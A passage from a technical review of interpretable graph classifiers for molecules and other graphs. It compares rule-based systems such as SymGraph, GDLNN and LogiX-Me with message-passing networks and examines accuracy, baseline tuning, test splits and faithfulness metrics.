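| BA-2Motifs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GDLNN is more accurate than PL4XGL on seven datasets and equal on two, with an average gain of 4.9 points. Jeon and Park attribute the gain to the network's ability to capture more complex patterns, but much of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that PL4XGL ignores every match except the best one. If a molecule matches one "active" pattern with a score of 0.91 and five unrelated "inactive" patterns with scores of 0.90, PL4XGL predicts "active" even though most of the evidence favors "inactive".

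ProgNet's results are consistent with this explanation. It adds up a score for every matching pattern, and on NCI1 it recovers 8.8 of the 10.6 points between PL4XGL and GDLNN. The score of a pattern *P* for class *c* in graph *G* is

$$\alpha(G,c,P)=e_P(G)\cdot(v_c^\top h_P)\cdot(h_G^\top W h_P)$$

Here *e<sub>P</sub>*(*G*) is 1 if the pattern matches and 0 otherwise, and the other symbols are learned vectors and a learned matrix. The scores add up exactly to the total for the class. However, *h<sub>G</sub>* comes from a message-passing network, so the same pattern can count for a class in one molecule and against it in another. A reader can check the addition but must run the network to know the scores for a new molecule.

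### What GDLNN loses in faithfulness

A user needs a second method to find out why GDLNN chose a label. Jeon and Park use LIME, which varies the inputs around one example, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted model to the results. They treat the patterns with the largest weights as important. They then delete atoms from the molecule for as long as every important pattern that matched it still matches. The part that remains is the explanation.

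Their fidelity score measures how much accuracy drops when the model sees only the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=\frac{C_{\text{whole}}-C_{\text{expl}}}{N}$$

Of the *N* test graphs, the model classifies *C*<sub>whole</sub> correctly when it sees the whole graph and *C*<sub>expl</sub> correctly when it sees only the explanation. Fidelity compares these two counts, and a lower score is better. Sparsity, the average share of nodes that the explanation leaves out, is also needed because a method could get a perfect fidelity of 0 by returning the whole graph.

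The formula can understate how many predictions changed, because a wrong prediction that becomes right cancels a right one that becomes wrong. If 10 of 100 predictions change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the fidelity is 0.04, even though 16 predictions changed.

Jeon and colleagues prove that PL4XGL always scores 0. Its explanation is the part of the graph that the winning pattern matched, so the pattern still matches after the rest of the graph is removed. GDL has no negation, so removing the rest cannot create a match for a better pattern. The same pattern therefore wins again and gives the same label.

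Even with this guarantee, the pattern is only part of the rule. The classifier assigns the pattern's class when the pattern matches and no higher-scoring pattern for another class does. If the molecule also contained a group that matched a higher-scoring pattern for the other class, the label would change, even though the first pattern would still match.

GDLNN has no such guarantee, and the network on top makes its explanations less faithful than PL4XGL's. Deleting atoms can also remove patterns that the network used together but LIME left out. Jeon and Park also compared GDLNN with GIN, a message-passing network, explained post hoc by SubgraphX. GDLNN had a better balance of fidelity and sparsity on eight of the nine datasets, all except BBBP.

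ProgNet's fidelity is 0.06 on NCI1 but 0.18 on Mutagenicity and 0.40 on PROTEINS, where ProgNet is nine points more accurate than PL4XGL. Its scores still add up exactly on PROTEINS, so the problem comes from reducing them to a subgraph. The explanation keeps only patterns whose scores exceed a threshold, and the network computes new scores for the smaller graph.

### LogiX-Me and its teacher

LogiX-Me uses logic layers throughout, so the comparison with its teacher covers more than the final step. Palumbo and colleagues trained a teacher that has the same overall architecture but can also use negative weights. Accuracy is again in per cent.

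| Dataset | Teacher | LogiX-Me | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 71.6 ± 8.0 | 85.3 ± 4.4 | +13.7 |
| PROTEINS | 72.9 ± 6.8 | 75.2 ± 6.2 | +2.3 |
| BBBP | 85.2 ± 1.8 | 86.4 ± 2.0 | +1.2 |
| NCI1 | 80.2 ± 1.7 | 77.6 ± 1.7 | −2.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 82.5 ± 2.0 | 78.6 ± 3.0 | −3.9 |
| Reddit-Binary (online discussions) | 94.6 ± 1.2 | 87.8 ± 3.3 | −6.8 |

Both models reached 100% on the two artificial graph-classification datasets. The gain on MUTAG is weak evidence that logical constraints can improve accuracy, because the teacher performs poorly there. About two thirds of the compounds in MUTAG are mutagenic, so always answering "mutagenic" would score about 66%, and the chemists' linear regression reached 89%. LogiX-Me also trains further on the class labels after copying the teacher, so its advantage may come from the extra training.

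The losses are more informative because the teacher is strong on those datasets. The loss on Reddit-Binary is twice the larger of the two standard deviations. It may still understate how much accuracy logic layers lose, because the teacher's training already pushes its values towards 0 and 1, and an ordinary network trained without that constraint might be more accurate than the teacher.

### Why importance scores are not a rule

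Geng and colleagues call the forest version of SymGraph a "gray-box" model and explain it by feature importance, which measures how much each predicate contributes to the splits. Importance shows which predicates matter but not how the model combines them. Suppose two predicates, A and B, each hold for half of the molecules, independently of each other. A forest might learn any of these rules for "mutagenic":

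- A and B
- A or B
- exactly one of A and B

All three treat A and B symmetrically, so each predicate has an importance of 0.5 in every case, apart from random variation. A chemist cannot tell from those two numbers whether a molecule with both A and B is mutagenic. The numbers also leave out the thresholds, so "at least one" and "at least four" look the same.

LIME's weights are signed, but they apply to one molecule at a time. Under the third rule, A supports "mutagenic" in a molecule without B and counts against it in a molecule with B. Each explanation is right for its molecule, but neither gives the rule. The explanations can also be long. In Jeon and Park's experiments, LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 patterns for each one.

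A random forest can be written exactly as a set of logical formulas. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes each class by a formula built from the formulas of the forest's trees. With three trees and two classes, a class wins if trees 1 and 2 vote for it, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. If each tree has 24 paths to that class, the full formula has 3 × 24 × 24 = 1,728 clauses before simplification. In a forest of 100 trees, about 10<sup>29</sup> groups of 51 trees could form the majority. A program can work with a compact version of such a formula, but the full rule is too long for a person to read.

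Another option is to train a small tree to imitate the complex model. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a simple graph network, using the network's predictions as the tree's training labels. Any disagreement between the tree and the network then comes from the choice of predicates or the limit on the tree's size. The imitation also has to be compared with a tree trained directly on the real labels, so the benchmark *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) includes an ordinary decision tree alongside the methods that simplify a forest. If the imitation is no more accurate, the builder may as well use the ordinary tree and drop the forest.

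### Measuring the size of a rule

Rule-based classifiers differ in how much there is to read. Palumbo and colleagues define complexity as the number of literals and operators in the rule, where a literal is a single condition such as "nitro groups ≥ 1" or its negation. Other useful measures are the number of different predicates, clauses and tree leaves, and the number of definitions a reader must look up to trace the rule back to atoms and bonds.

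SymGraph limits the trees used in its genetic search to 48 leaves, or 32 for BBBP. Geng and colleagues do not give the size of the final trees, but the limit gives an idea of the scale. A tree with 48 leaves has 47 splits, and its size as a rule depends on its shape:

| Measure | Balanced tree | Most lopsided tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clauses, for both classes together | 48 | 48 |
| Different predicates, at most | 47 | 47 |
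| Literals in the longest clause | 6 | 47 |
| Literals in all clauses | 272 | 1,175 |

These are upper limits, because several thresholds on the same count can merge into one range. Explaining one prediction in the balanced tree takes at most six conditions, which is manageable, but checking the whole classifier for mistakes means reading up to 272 conditions.

Each condition also refers to a predicate with its own definition. A SymGraph predicate combines a shape with a path through a second tree of up to 16 leaves. If that tree is balanced and has all 16 leaves, each path contains four conditions, so a clause with six literals expands to six count thresholds, six shapes and about 24 conditions on their contents. In LogiX-Me, a reader may have to trace a rule back through eleven logic layers, two in each of the usual five message-passing layers and one in the readout.

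A rule that Geng and colleagues print for BAMultiShapes shows how trees lengthen rules. The planted rule for class 1, "at least two of house, wheel and grid", takes three clauses with six literals and three predicates. The printed rule for the same class also has three clauses, but 15 literals and nine predicates. Ten of the literals are negations, because the rule includes every test on each path, even those that failed. The printed tree has a depth of only five, to save space, so the 97.5% accuracy may be that of a larger tree. Anyone reporting such a system should give the accuracy and size of the same tree.

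PL4XGL's individual predictions are easy to read. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, the explanations cover about 21% of a graph's nodes. But the full classifier for Mutagenicity is a ranked list of up to 3,470 patterns, one for each training graph. Size is also only an indirect measure of readability. The ProgNet paper acknowledges that no user study tested whether people can understand its patterns.

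### Does accuracy have to suffer?

The best-known argument that readability does not reduce accuracy comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that when data has meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One example is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary system used in US courts. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models are almost as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

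Predicate counts are meaningful features, so SymGraph is a fair test of Rudin's argument. The results on BBBP, BACE and the artificial datasets fit the argument reasonably well, but the gap of 7.9 points on NCI1 does not. However, Rudin's claim is about the best simple model, which may be hard to find, and SymGraph builds its tree greedily, one split at a time. If the tree counts as readable, a readable model need not lose more than 7.9 points to the forest on NCI1. A tree limited to eight leaves might lose more. A plot of accuracy against the number of leaves would settle this, but Geng and colleagues do not report one.

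Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. GDLNN's worse fidelity supports this. Rudin also argues that readable models help people find errors in their data and so improve accuracy over time. None of these experiments tests that, because each uses a fixed benchmark that nobody corrects.

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, had earlier taken the opposing view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), writing that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in prediction. SymGraph's results on seven of the eight real datasets are consistent with his claim. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) raises a different objection, that a deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to understand than a small neural network. The list of 3,470 patterns is a good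 example.

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, since doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms they don't understand. For a laboratory that only needs to choose which compounds to test, 65 fewer errors on NCI1 may well be worth more than a readable rule. The rule becomes more valuable if chemists will use it to redesign a molecule, because they need to know which change would alter the prediction.

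An obvious compromise also remains untested in these systems. A single TELL layer could give each GDL pattern a fixed weight and convert the weighted sum into an exact rule. ProgNet's results suggest that much of GDLNN's advantage comes from combining several patterns, which does not require a neural network. The patterns already output 0 or 1, as TELL requires. The rule could still be very long, so a builder would need to start from a small vocabulary, such as ProgNet's 23 patterns for MUTAG.

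## Comparing accuracy with message-passing networks

SymGraph's tree and forest share the same predicates, so the accuracy gap between them is fairly easy to attribute to the choice of classifier. A comparison with a message-passing network is harder to interpret, because the result also depends on how well the experimenter set up and tuned the network. In the published tables, several networks failed to learn anything, and some strong baselines that take little compute are missing.

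### A procedure for a fair comparison

A builder who wants to compare a rule-based classifier with a network can follow these steps:

1. Fix the training, validation and test graphs first, and use the same ones for every method.
2. Make every choice on the validation graphs, including the number of hops or layers, the size of the vocabulary and the moment to stop training.
3. Give every method the same node and edge features and a similar amount of tuning.
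4. Add cheap baselines, such as always answering with the most common class, a model that sees the nodes but not the edges, and a random forest on simple substructure counts.
5. Compare the methods graph by graph as well as by their averages.
6. Test the classifier that people will read. If the rule comes from a tree, the forest's accuracy is beside the point.
7. Report the time for everything, including searches and rule extraction.

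Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue for much of this in *Position*. They want every graph benchmark to come with tuned baselines, including some that ignore the edges. Bechler-Speicher also led the development of GNAN, one of the baselines below.

### SymGraph against nine other models

Geng and colleagues compared SymGraph with four message-passing networks and five self-explainable ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. It leaves out ClinTox, where all the methods score within 1.5 points of each other.

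| Model | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP | BACE | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN | 74.7 | 81.6 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 71.1 | 49.4 | 58.3 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.3 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 72.3 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| GAT | 75.3 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| GIN | 88.4 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
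| GNAN | – | 55.4 | 52.1 | 23.5 | – | 59.6 | – | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| GIB | 85.3 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 69.2 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| KerGNN | 69.0 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 82.4 | 57.0 | 70.6 | 51.3 | 97.9 | 82.7 |
| PIGNN | 77.0 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 84.2 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 99.4 | 85.4 |
| LogiX-GIN | 87.4 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SymGraph, tree | 82.6 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 80.6 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
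| SymGraph, forest | 90.5 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The forest has the highest score, or ties for it, on every dataset except BAMultiShapes. It outperforms GIN on every dataset except BA-2Motifs, where the two tie, although Geng and colleagues say that it outperforms GIN on all of them.

The readable tree trails GIN on all five molecular datasets in the table, by 2.8 points on average, with the largest gaps on MUTAG (5.8 points) and NCI1 (4.4). It beats GIN on PROTEINS, but GIN is the weakest of the four message-passing networks there, and the tree beats GraphSAGE by only 0.6 points. The reported margin of about 6 points over LogiX-GIN is also for the forest; the tree's margin averages 1.1 points across PROTEINS, Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP.

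In this table, LogiX-GIN is 1.0 to 5.9 points less accurate than GIN on six of the seven real datasets. Ragno and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive.

### Networks that learned nothing

Some of these scores come from models that predict the same class for every graph. GNAN scored 59.6% on PROTEINS and 23.5% on BBBP, with a standard deviation of 0.0 on both, although a neural network's scores normally vary a little across five training seeds. The scores roughly match the share of proteins in the larger class and the share of BBBP compounds that do not cross the blood–brain barrier. GNAN apparently predicted "does not cross" for every BBBP compound. Predicting "crosses" for every compound would have scored about 76.5%, only six points below KerGNN.

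Geng and colleagues report that GNAN's training loss never converged in their experiments and that its developers could not supply the configuration behind GNAN's published results. The developers confirmed that the released code is numerically sensitive and suggested a grid search, but that also failed to find a working configuration. The GNAN row therefore doesn't show how accurate a working GNAN would be, and a builder can ignore it.

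Two other pairs of scores look suspicious. On BAMultiShapes, GraphSAGE scored 50.6 ± 2.1 and GAT 49.4 ± 2.1. On IMDB-BINARY, GAT scored 50.6 ± 2.1 and GCN 49.4 ± 2.1. Each pair adds up to exactly 100 and has equal standard deviations, which would happen if one model always predicted the first class and the other always predicted the second.

Accuracy hides such failures when the classes are unbalanced, as the ClinTox scores illustrate. On a two-class problem, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class.

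### The same baseline in two papers

GCN scored 58.3% on BA-2Motifs in the SymGraph experiments of Geng and colleagues but 99.8% in those of Jeon and Park, probably because the node features differed. Jeon and Park gave each node its number of neighbours as a feature. Geng and colleagues do not state which node features they used, but their results are consistent with all nodes starting with the same vector *x*.

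GAT takes a weighted average over a node's neighbours, with weights α that add up to 1. GraphSAGE usually takes a plain average. If all the vectors are equal, averaging changes nothing:

$$\sum_{w}\alpha_{vw}\,Wx = Wx$$

When all nodes start with the same features, networks that average over neighbours, such as GAT and GraphSAGE, give every node in every graph the same vector after each layer. GIN sums the neighbours' vectors, so a node with three neighbours gets a different result from a node with two. GCN divides by the square roots of the neighbour counts, which preserves some information about those counts. On BA-2Motifs, GAT and GraphSAGE both scored 48.2 ± 0.8%, GCN did slightly better, and GIN reached 100%.

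Two node-classification tasks in the same paper support this explanation. On both, GAT and GraphSAGE scored the same as a model that always predicts the largest class: 42.9% on BAShapes (300 of 700 nodes) and 41.5% on TreeGrid (511 of 1,231). The low scores on the artificial datasets are therefore due to a missing input, which an experimenter can add with a line of code.

Using neighbour counts as features makes BA-2Motifs almost too easy. Jeon and Park also tested a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that pools the node features and ignores the edges, and it too scored 99.8%. One class contains a house and the other a ring of five nodes, which has one edge fewer. The house's extra edge raises the average number of neighbours in a 25-node graph by 0.08, which is enough to separate the classes. A high score on this version of the dataset is therefore not evidence that a model has found the house.

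Baseline scores also differ between experiments on real data. GIN scored 88.4% on MUTAG and 87.7% on BBBP in the SymGraph experiments, but 94.0% and 82.9% in Jeon and Park's. GAT's accuracy on NCI1 fell from 78.0% to 65.8% between the two. GIN's 68.5% on PROTEINS is well below the 76.2% that Bevilacqua and colleagues reported under a different protocol, so the forest's 10.4-point lead there may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

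LogiX-GIN's scores vary less between papers. Those reported by Palumbo and colleagues are within 1.3 points of those from Geng and colleagues on four of the five real datasets that both papers include. The exception is MUTAG, where LogiX-GIN scores 81.1% in one paper and 87.4% in the other. SymGraph's tree scores 82.6% on MUTAG, so whether it beats LogiX-GIN depends on which figure is used. Comparisons across papers are therefore unsafe, even for the same model on the same dataset.

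### How much tuning the baselines received

Geng and colleagues trained all four message-passing networks with one fixed configuration, including 32 numbers per node, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.001. They describe no search for better settings for these networks, but they ran an extensive grid search for KerGNN. They did the same for GIB, PIGNN and LogiX-GIN on datasets for which the developers of those models had published no settings. The message-passing networks therefore got the least tuning, even though they are the most important ones for a rule-based classifier to match.

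The stopping rule also could not detect overfitting. Training ended after 3,000 epochs, or earlier if accuracy on the training graphs had not improved for 200 epochs. A network can keep improving on its training graphs long after it has started to get worse on new ones, and detecting this requires validation graphs.

Jeon and Park did better at tuning the baselines. They allowed 96 combinations of pooling, learning rate, width and weight decay for the message-passing networks and 54 combinations for GDLNN, and chose among them using validation graphs. The only black-box model in Palumbo and colleagues' table is LogiX-Me's teacher, although they call LogiX-Me competitive with "black-box baselines".

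Tuning can change results considerably. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retrained GINE, a version of GIN that uses edge features, on a large dataset of molecular energies. Papers had cited a GINE error of 0.1195 since 2021. A larger, newly tuned GINE reached 0.0913, 24% lower and close to the errors of graph transformers that had seemed much more accurate. The new network had six times as many parameters, so the old network's higher error was partly due to its smaller size.

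Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, improved GCN, GIN and a third classic network, GatedGCN, with six standard techniques:

- edge features in the messages
- normalisation
- dropout
- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output
- a small feed-forward network after each layer
- positional encodings, which describe where a node sits in the graph

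The improved networks ranked in the top three on all 14 graph-level datasets and first on eight. The other models were mostly graph transformers, and the datasets were much larger than MUTAG or BBBP, so these results don't show how a well-tuned GIN would compare with SymGraph.

Luo and colleagues used random-walk positional encodings, which record how likely a random walk is to be back at its starting node after a given number of steps. After three steps, that probability is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in a hexagon, where every return takes an even number of steps. A message-passing network with this input can therefore distinguish two triangles from one hexagon, so a comparison with plain GIN does not show that rules are more expressive than message passing in general.

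### Which graphs end up in the test set

SymGraph used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, while some baselines kept their original split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Geng and colleagues consider this fair because every method trains on 80% of the graphs. That is reasonable with respect to training data, and a separate validation set could help the baselines. But the methods are tested on different graphs, and some test sets are half as large as others.

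A more serious problem is that SymGraph has no separate validation set. The number of hops and the limit on leaves vary between datasets, and Geng and colleagues do not say which graphs they used to choose these values. If test accuracy influenced the choice, the published scores are too high.

For molecules, measured accuracy also depends on how the data are split. A random split, which Jeon and Park used, often puts close relatives of a test molecule into the training set. A scaffold split groups molecules by their core ring system and puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The test then measures performance on new families of compounds, which is closer to what a chemist usually needs.

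Scaffold splits could lower SymGraph's accuracy in particular. A new ring system may produce neighbourhood shapes that never occurred in training, and atoms with such neighbourhoods satisfy no predicate. GDL patterns tolerate extra atoms, so they might transfer better, but neither paper tests these possibilities.

### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample, so accuracy has a sampling error. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* test graphs, the standard error is

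$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a test set of one fifth of the graphs, assuming a true accuracy of 85%. The last two columns give SymGraph's lead over GIN. All figures except the number of graphs are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test graphs | Value of one graph | Standard error | Tree minus GIN | Forest minus GIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 38 | 2.6 | 5.8 | −5.8 | +2.1 |
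| IMDB-BINARY | 200 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +5.0 | +9.1 |
| PROTEINS | 223 | 0.4 | 2.4 | +4.4 | +10.4 |
| BACE | 303 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| BBBP | 410 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| NCI1 | 822 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −4.4 | +3.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 867 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.6 | +1.8 |

On MUTAG, the forest's lead over GIN amounts to less than one molecule per test set. Averaging over five seeds reduces the random error, but by less than five independent test sets would, because the splits all come from the same 188 compounds. The evidence that the tree does worse on NCI1 is much stronger.

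Including ClinTox, the forest beats GIN on all nine datasets where the two don't tie. If they were equally good, that would happen about once in 500 times, so the forest is almost certainly better than GIN as Geng and colleagues trained it. The tree beats GIN on four datasets and loses on five, which is no evidence that either is generally better.

A paired comparison gets more information from the same test graphs by focusing on those where the two classifiers disagree, since only these can show which is more accurate. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 6 of the 38 MUTAG molecules, and the first is right on four of those. Its accuracy is 5.3 points higher, but if a fair coin toss decided each disagreement, it would still win at least four of the six 34% of the time. Geng and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, which are not enough to run this test.

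Jeon and Park report 95% confidence intervals, but these probably leave out the sampling error. PL4XGL's interval is zero on all nine datasets, which suggests that the five runs shared a single split and that the intervals measure only the randomness of training. GDLNN's score of 100% on MUTAG comes from about 19 test molecules, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 19 right about one time in 20.

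### How much the edges contribute

Jeon and Park's MLP also shows how accurate a model can be on real datasets without using any connections. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dataset | MLP without edges | GIN | GDLNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 93.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| BBBP | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| BACE | 81.3 | 81.1 | 84.4 |
| PROTEINS | 71.7 | 71.3 | 68.1 |
| NCI1 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
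| ENZYMES | 54.3 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| PTC | 49.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

On the first five datasets, GIN is at most one point better than the MLP, and on three of them it is slightly worse. A classifier that beats GIN there may not have beaten a model that makes good use of structure. PL4XGL, the most readable of the GDL systems, is less accurate than the MLP on Mutagenicity, NCI1, PROTEINS and ENZYMES.

All three message-passing networks are more accurate than GDLNN on PROTEINS, and GDLNN leads GIN by 0.1 points on Mutagenicity, although Jeon and Park say that it is consistently more accurate than these networks. Its results on BBBP, ENZYMES and NCI1 are better evidence that the mined patterns capture something useful.

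Bechler-Speicher and colleagues ran a similar check on BBBP, BACE and HIV. They used ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive graphs above negative ones and equals 50 for random guessing. On BBBP, a model without edges scored 64.9, and three message-passing networks scored between 64.1 and 66.7. Edges helped more on HIV, where the model without them scored 63.8 and the message-passing networks scored between 67.2 and 69.7.

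They also replaced each molecule's bonds with a fixed, regular pattern of edges that contains no chemical information. By their count, the networks did as well or better with these edges in five of nine cases, but on BBBP all three networks got worse, by between 2.5 and 8.4 points. With only three seeds and standard deviations of up to 12.4 points on BACE, the experiment supports only the modest conclusion that these benchmarks are poor tests of how well a model uses structure.

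They also criticize the field more broadly for relying too heavily on small two-dimensional molecular graphs and treating minor gains on them as progress. They single out MUTAG as too small for reliable comparisons and note that some datasets contain wrong labels. They recommend larger datasets chosen with domain experts, and competitions with hidden test sets.

### Fingerprints and kernels

None of the comparisons with SymGraph, GDLNN or LogiX-Me includes the standard baseline from chemistry, a random forest on circular fingerprints (also called Morgan fingerprints or ECFP). To compute a fingerprint, a program gives each atom an identifier, then in each round hashes it together with the neighbours' identifiers and the types of the bonds. This is colour refinement with bond types added. After two rounds, the identifiers describe neighbourhoods of up to two hops, and the program uses a list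 of, say, 2,048 bits to record which identifiers occur.

SymGraph's forest is very similar to a fingerprint forest, since both classify molecules by the types of atom-centred neighbourhood they contain. The main differences are that SymGraph counts occurrences, merges similar contents with decision trees and writes a condition for each type. A fingerprint keeps the exact contents, so it separates nitrobenzene from benzoic acid without learning the distinction. If a fingerprint forest were as accurate as SymGraph's, readability would be the only justification for the orbits and the genetic search.

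Recent results suggest that this is a demanding baseline:

- *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) tested a forest on 217 standard molecular descriptors against Chemprop, a message-passing network for molecules, in predicting antibiotic activity. On identical splits, the forest's area under the precision–recall curve was higher by 0.046, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.081 in a paired test.
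- *Multi-RF Fusion with Multi-GNN Blending for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.846 for fingerprint forests on a scaffold split and about 0.79 for GIN. Mixing in the networks with a weight of 12% still improved the result.
- *MolGraphBench* (2026) found that a support vector machine on fingerprints beat GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN at predicting a numerical measure of passage into the brain. On the small FreeSolv dataset, the best model combined GIN with fingerprints.

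*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) is closest to the SymGraph experiments because it also uses BBBP. In five-fold cross-validation, a forest on 2,048-bit fingerprints had the best ROC-AUC of four standard classifiers. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls fingerprints with tree ensembles a "strong and stubborn baseline" and warns that learned representations can lose to them on small datasets. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) finds that fixed fingerprints can give forests a strong advantage when data is scarce or unbalanced.

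These studies use other splits and often other tasks, so they don't show whether a fingerprint forest would beat SymGraph's 89.5% on BBBP. Testing this would take little compute. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) has a sensible setup that tries one and two rounds, tries lists of 1,024 and 2,048 bits, and drops bits that never vary in the training set. It also includes a variant, Sort & Slice, which usually predicts better than hashing substructures into a fixed number of bits. Hashing can assign two different substructures to the same bit, which makes that bit hard to interpret.

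Fingerprints need molecules, but the Weisfeiler–Leman kernel works for any graph. It counts how often each colour *c* occurs in each round *t* of the 1-WL test and measures the similarity of two graphs by multiplying their counts:

$$k(G,G')=\sum_{t}\sum_{c} n_c^t(G)\,n_c^t(G')$$

In the starting round, nitrobenzene has six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, and benzoic acid has seven carbons and two oxygens, which gives 6 × 7 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 46. After one round without bond types, the only colour the two molecules share is a carbon with two carbon neighbours. Each molecule has five of these carbons, which adds 5 × 5 = 25.

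A random forest can use the colour counts without the kernel. This baseline would also test the claim that SymGraph's accuracy comes from going beyond 1-WL, because the colour counts are the same for any two graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. If a forest on these counts matched SymGraph's forest, extra expressiveness could not be the reason for the gain over GIN. KerGNN, the only kernel method in the SymGraph table, does not provide this test because it is a neural network.

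### Training time

Geng and colleagues say that SymGraph trains 10 to 100 times faster than competing self-explainable methods, using only a CPU. The table shows each model's training time in their experiments as a multiple of SymGraph's.

| Model | PROTEINS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GIN | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| KerGNN | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| PIGNN | 6 | 27 | 23 | 34 |
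| GIB | 12 | 24 | 36 | 32 |
| LogiX-GIN | 43 | 21 | 42 | 60 |

The claim holds for LogiX-GIN and GIB on these datasets, and for PIGNN on three of the four. It does not hold for KerGNN, or for ordinary message-passing networks, which took at most about five times as long as SymGraph. On the two artificial datasets, LogiX-GIN took more than 200 times as long, but SymGraph skipped its genetic search there.

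GIN's training times also depend on the stopping rule. Each run continued until training accuracy had not improved for 200 epochs, or until it reached the limit of 3,000 epochs. Stopping based on validation accuracy would probably have shortened many runs and narrowed the gap.

Geng and colleagues report only "total runtime", without a breakdown. KerGNN took about 510 seconds on BBBP but 9,180 on BACE, which has fewer molecules, so some entries may include a grid search that others leave out. Rule extraction also matters, since it took longer than the entire training for a five-layer LogiX-GIN. SymGraph needed between 10 seconds and about six minutes per dataset, which makes it practical to repeat the whole procedure on many splits.

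## Defining and measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is harder to measure than accuracy, which can be checked against known labels. Outside artificial datasets, nobody has a list of what the model used for each decision. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes this as an unsolved evaluation problem. Most tests are therefore indirect. An experimenter changes part of a graph and records whether the prediction changes.

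### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose an explanation highlights a part *R* of a graph *G*, and *C* is the rest. The explanation is sufficient if changes to *C* leave the prediction as it was. It is necessary if changes to *R* alter the prediction. The most common scores make one drastic change each. Fid⁻ deletes everything except *R*, while Fid⁺ deletes *R*. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, define them for a graph with true label *y* as

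$$\mathrm{Fid}^-=\big|\mathbb{I}\{\hat y(G)=y\}-\mathbb{I}\{\hat y(R)=y\}\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+=\big|\mathbb{I}\{\hat y(G)=y\}-\mathbb{I}\{\hat y(C)=y\}\big|$$

and average them over the test graphs. Here *ŷ* is the model's prediction. A sufficient explanation has a low Fid⁻ and a necessary one has a high Fid⁺. The fidelity score that Jeon and Park used for GDLNN resembles Fid⁻ without the absolute value, which is why opposite changes can cancel out in it.

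Suppose a classifier labels a molecule "mutagenic" whenever it contains a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours, and that this label is correct for both molecules below. Dinitrobenzene is a benzene ring with two nitro groups.

| Molecule | Highlighted part | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| nitrobenzene | the nitro group | 0 | 1 |
| nitrobenzene | three ring carbons | 1 | 0 |
| nitrobenzene | the whole molecule | 0 | 1 |
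| dinitrobenzene | one nitro group | 0 | 0 |
| dinitrobenzene | both nitro groups | 0 | 1 |

In dinitrobenzene, one nitro group is enough for the label, but deleting it doesn't change the label because the other remains. An explanation that identifies one nitro group can therefore be correct and still fail the necessity test. Using the whole molecule as the explanation gets perfect scores but explains nothing, so these scores, like GDLNN's fidelity, have to be read together with sparsity.

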